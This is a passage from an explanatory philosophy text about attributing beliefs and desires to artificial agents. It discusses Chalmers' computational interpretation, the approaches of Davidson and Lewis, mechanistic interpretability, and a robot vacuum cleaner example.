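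The file could also conflict with the behaviour. If a sentence in her file describes her as wanting a party but she never does anything about it, an interpretationist should judge what she wants by what she does. The sentence would then be like a resolution that somebody wrote in a diary and ignored.

### Looking inside the program

An interpreter of an artificial agent can examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers uses the term *computational interpretation* for the project of working out a system's beliefs and desires from the algorithm it is running, the states it is in and relevant facts about its surroundings. For a neural network, this information includes its structure, inputs and outputs, history, connection strengths and the activity of each unit. Davidson started instead from attitudes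 to sentences, and Lewis from physical facts.

Chalmers points out that Lewis's approach, unlike Davidson's, fits well with *mechanistic interpretability*, research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, because in both an interpreter can use what happens inside the system. Engineers are also much closer to knowing all the relevant facts about a network than anyone could be to knowing every physical fact about Karl.

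Looking inside the robot vacuum cleaner would help us interpret its behaviour. Suppose its program calculates a number for each possible action and carries out the action with the highest number. The indifferent interpretation looks wrong, because the numbers affect what the robot does. If the robot gets stuck under the sofa, engineers may find that its program assigned a very low number to being stuck there and that its map contained a mistake. This would count against the interpretation on which the robot is always right.

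The reversed interpretation is still possible, because someone could insist that the numbers measure how much the robot dislikes each action. To exclude it, we have to assume that agents tend to do what they want and not what they hate. This assumption is normative, but much weaker than robust optimality. In a neural network, though, nobody has written code that calculates such a number. The interpreter first has to work out which patterns of activity, if any, represent how good an action is, and that is already part of the problem of interpretation.
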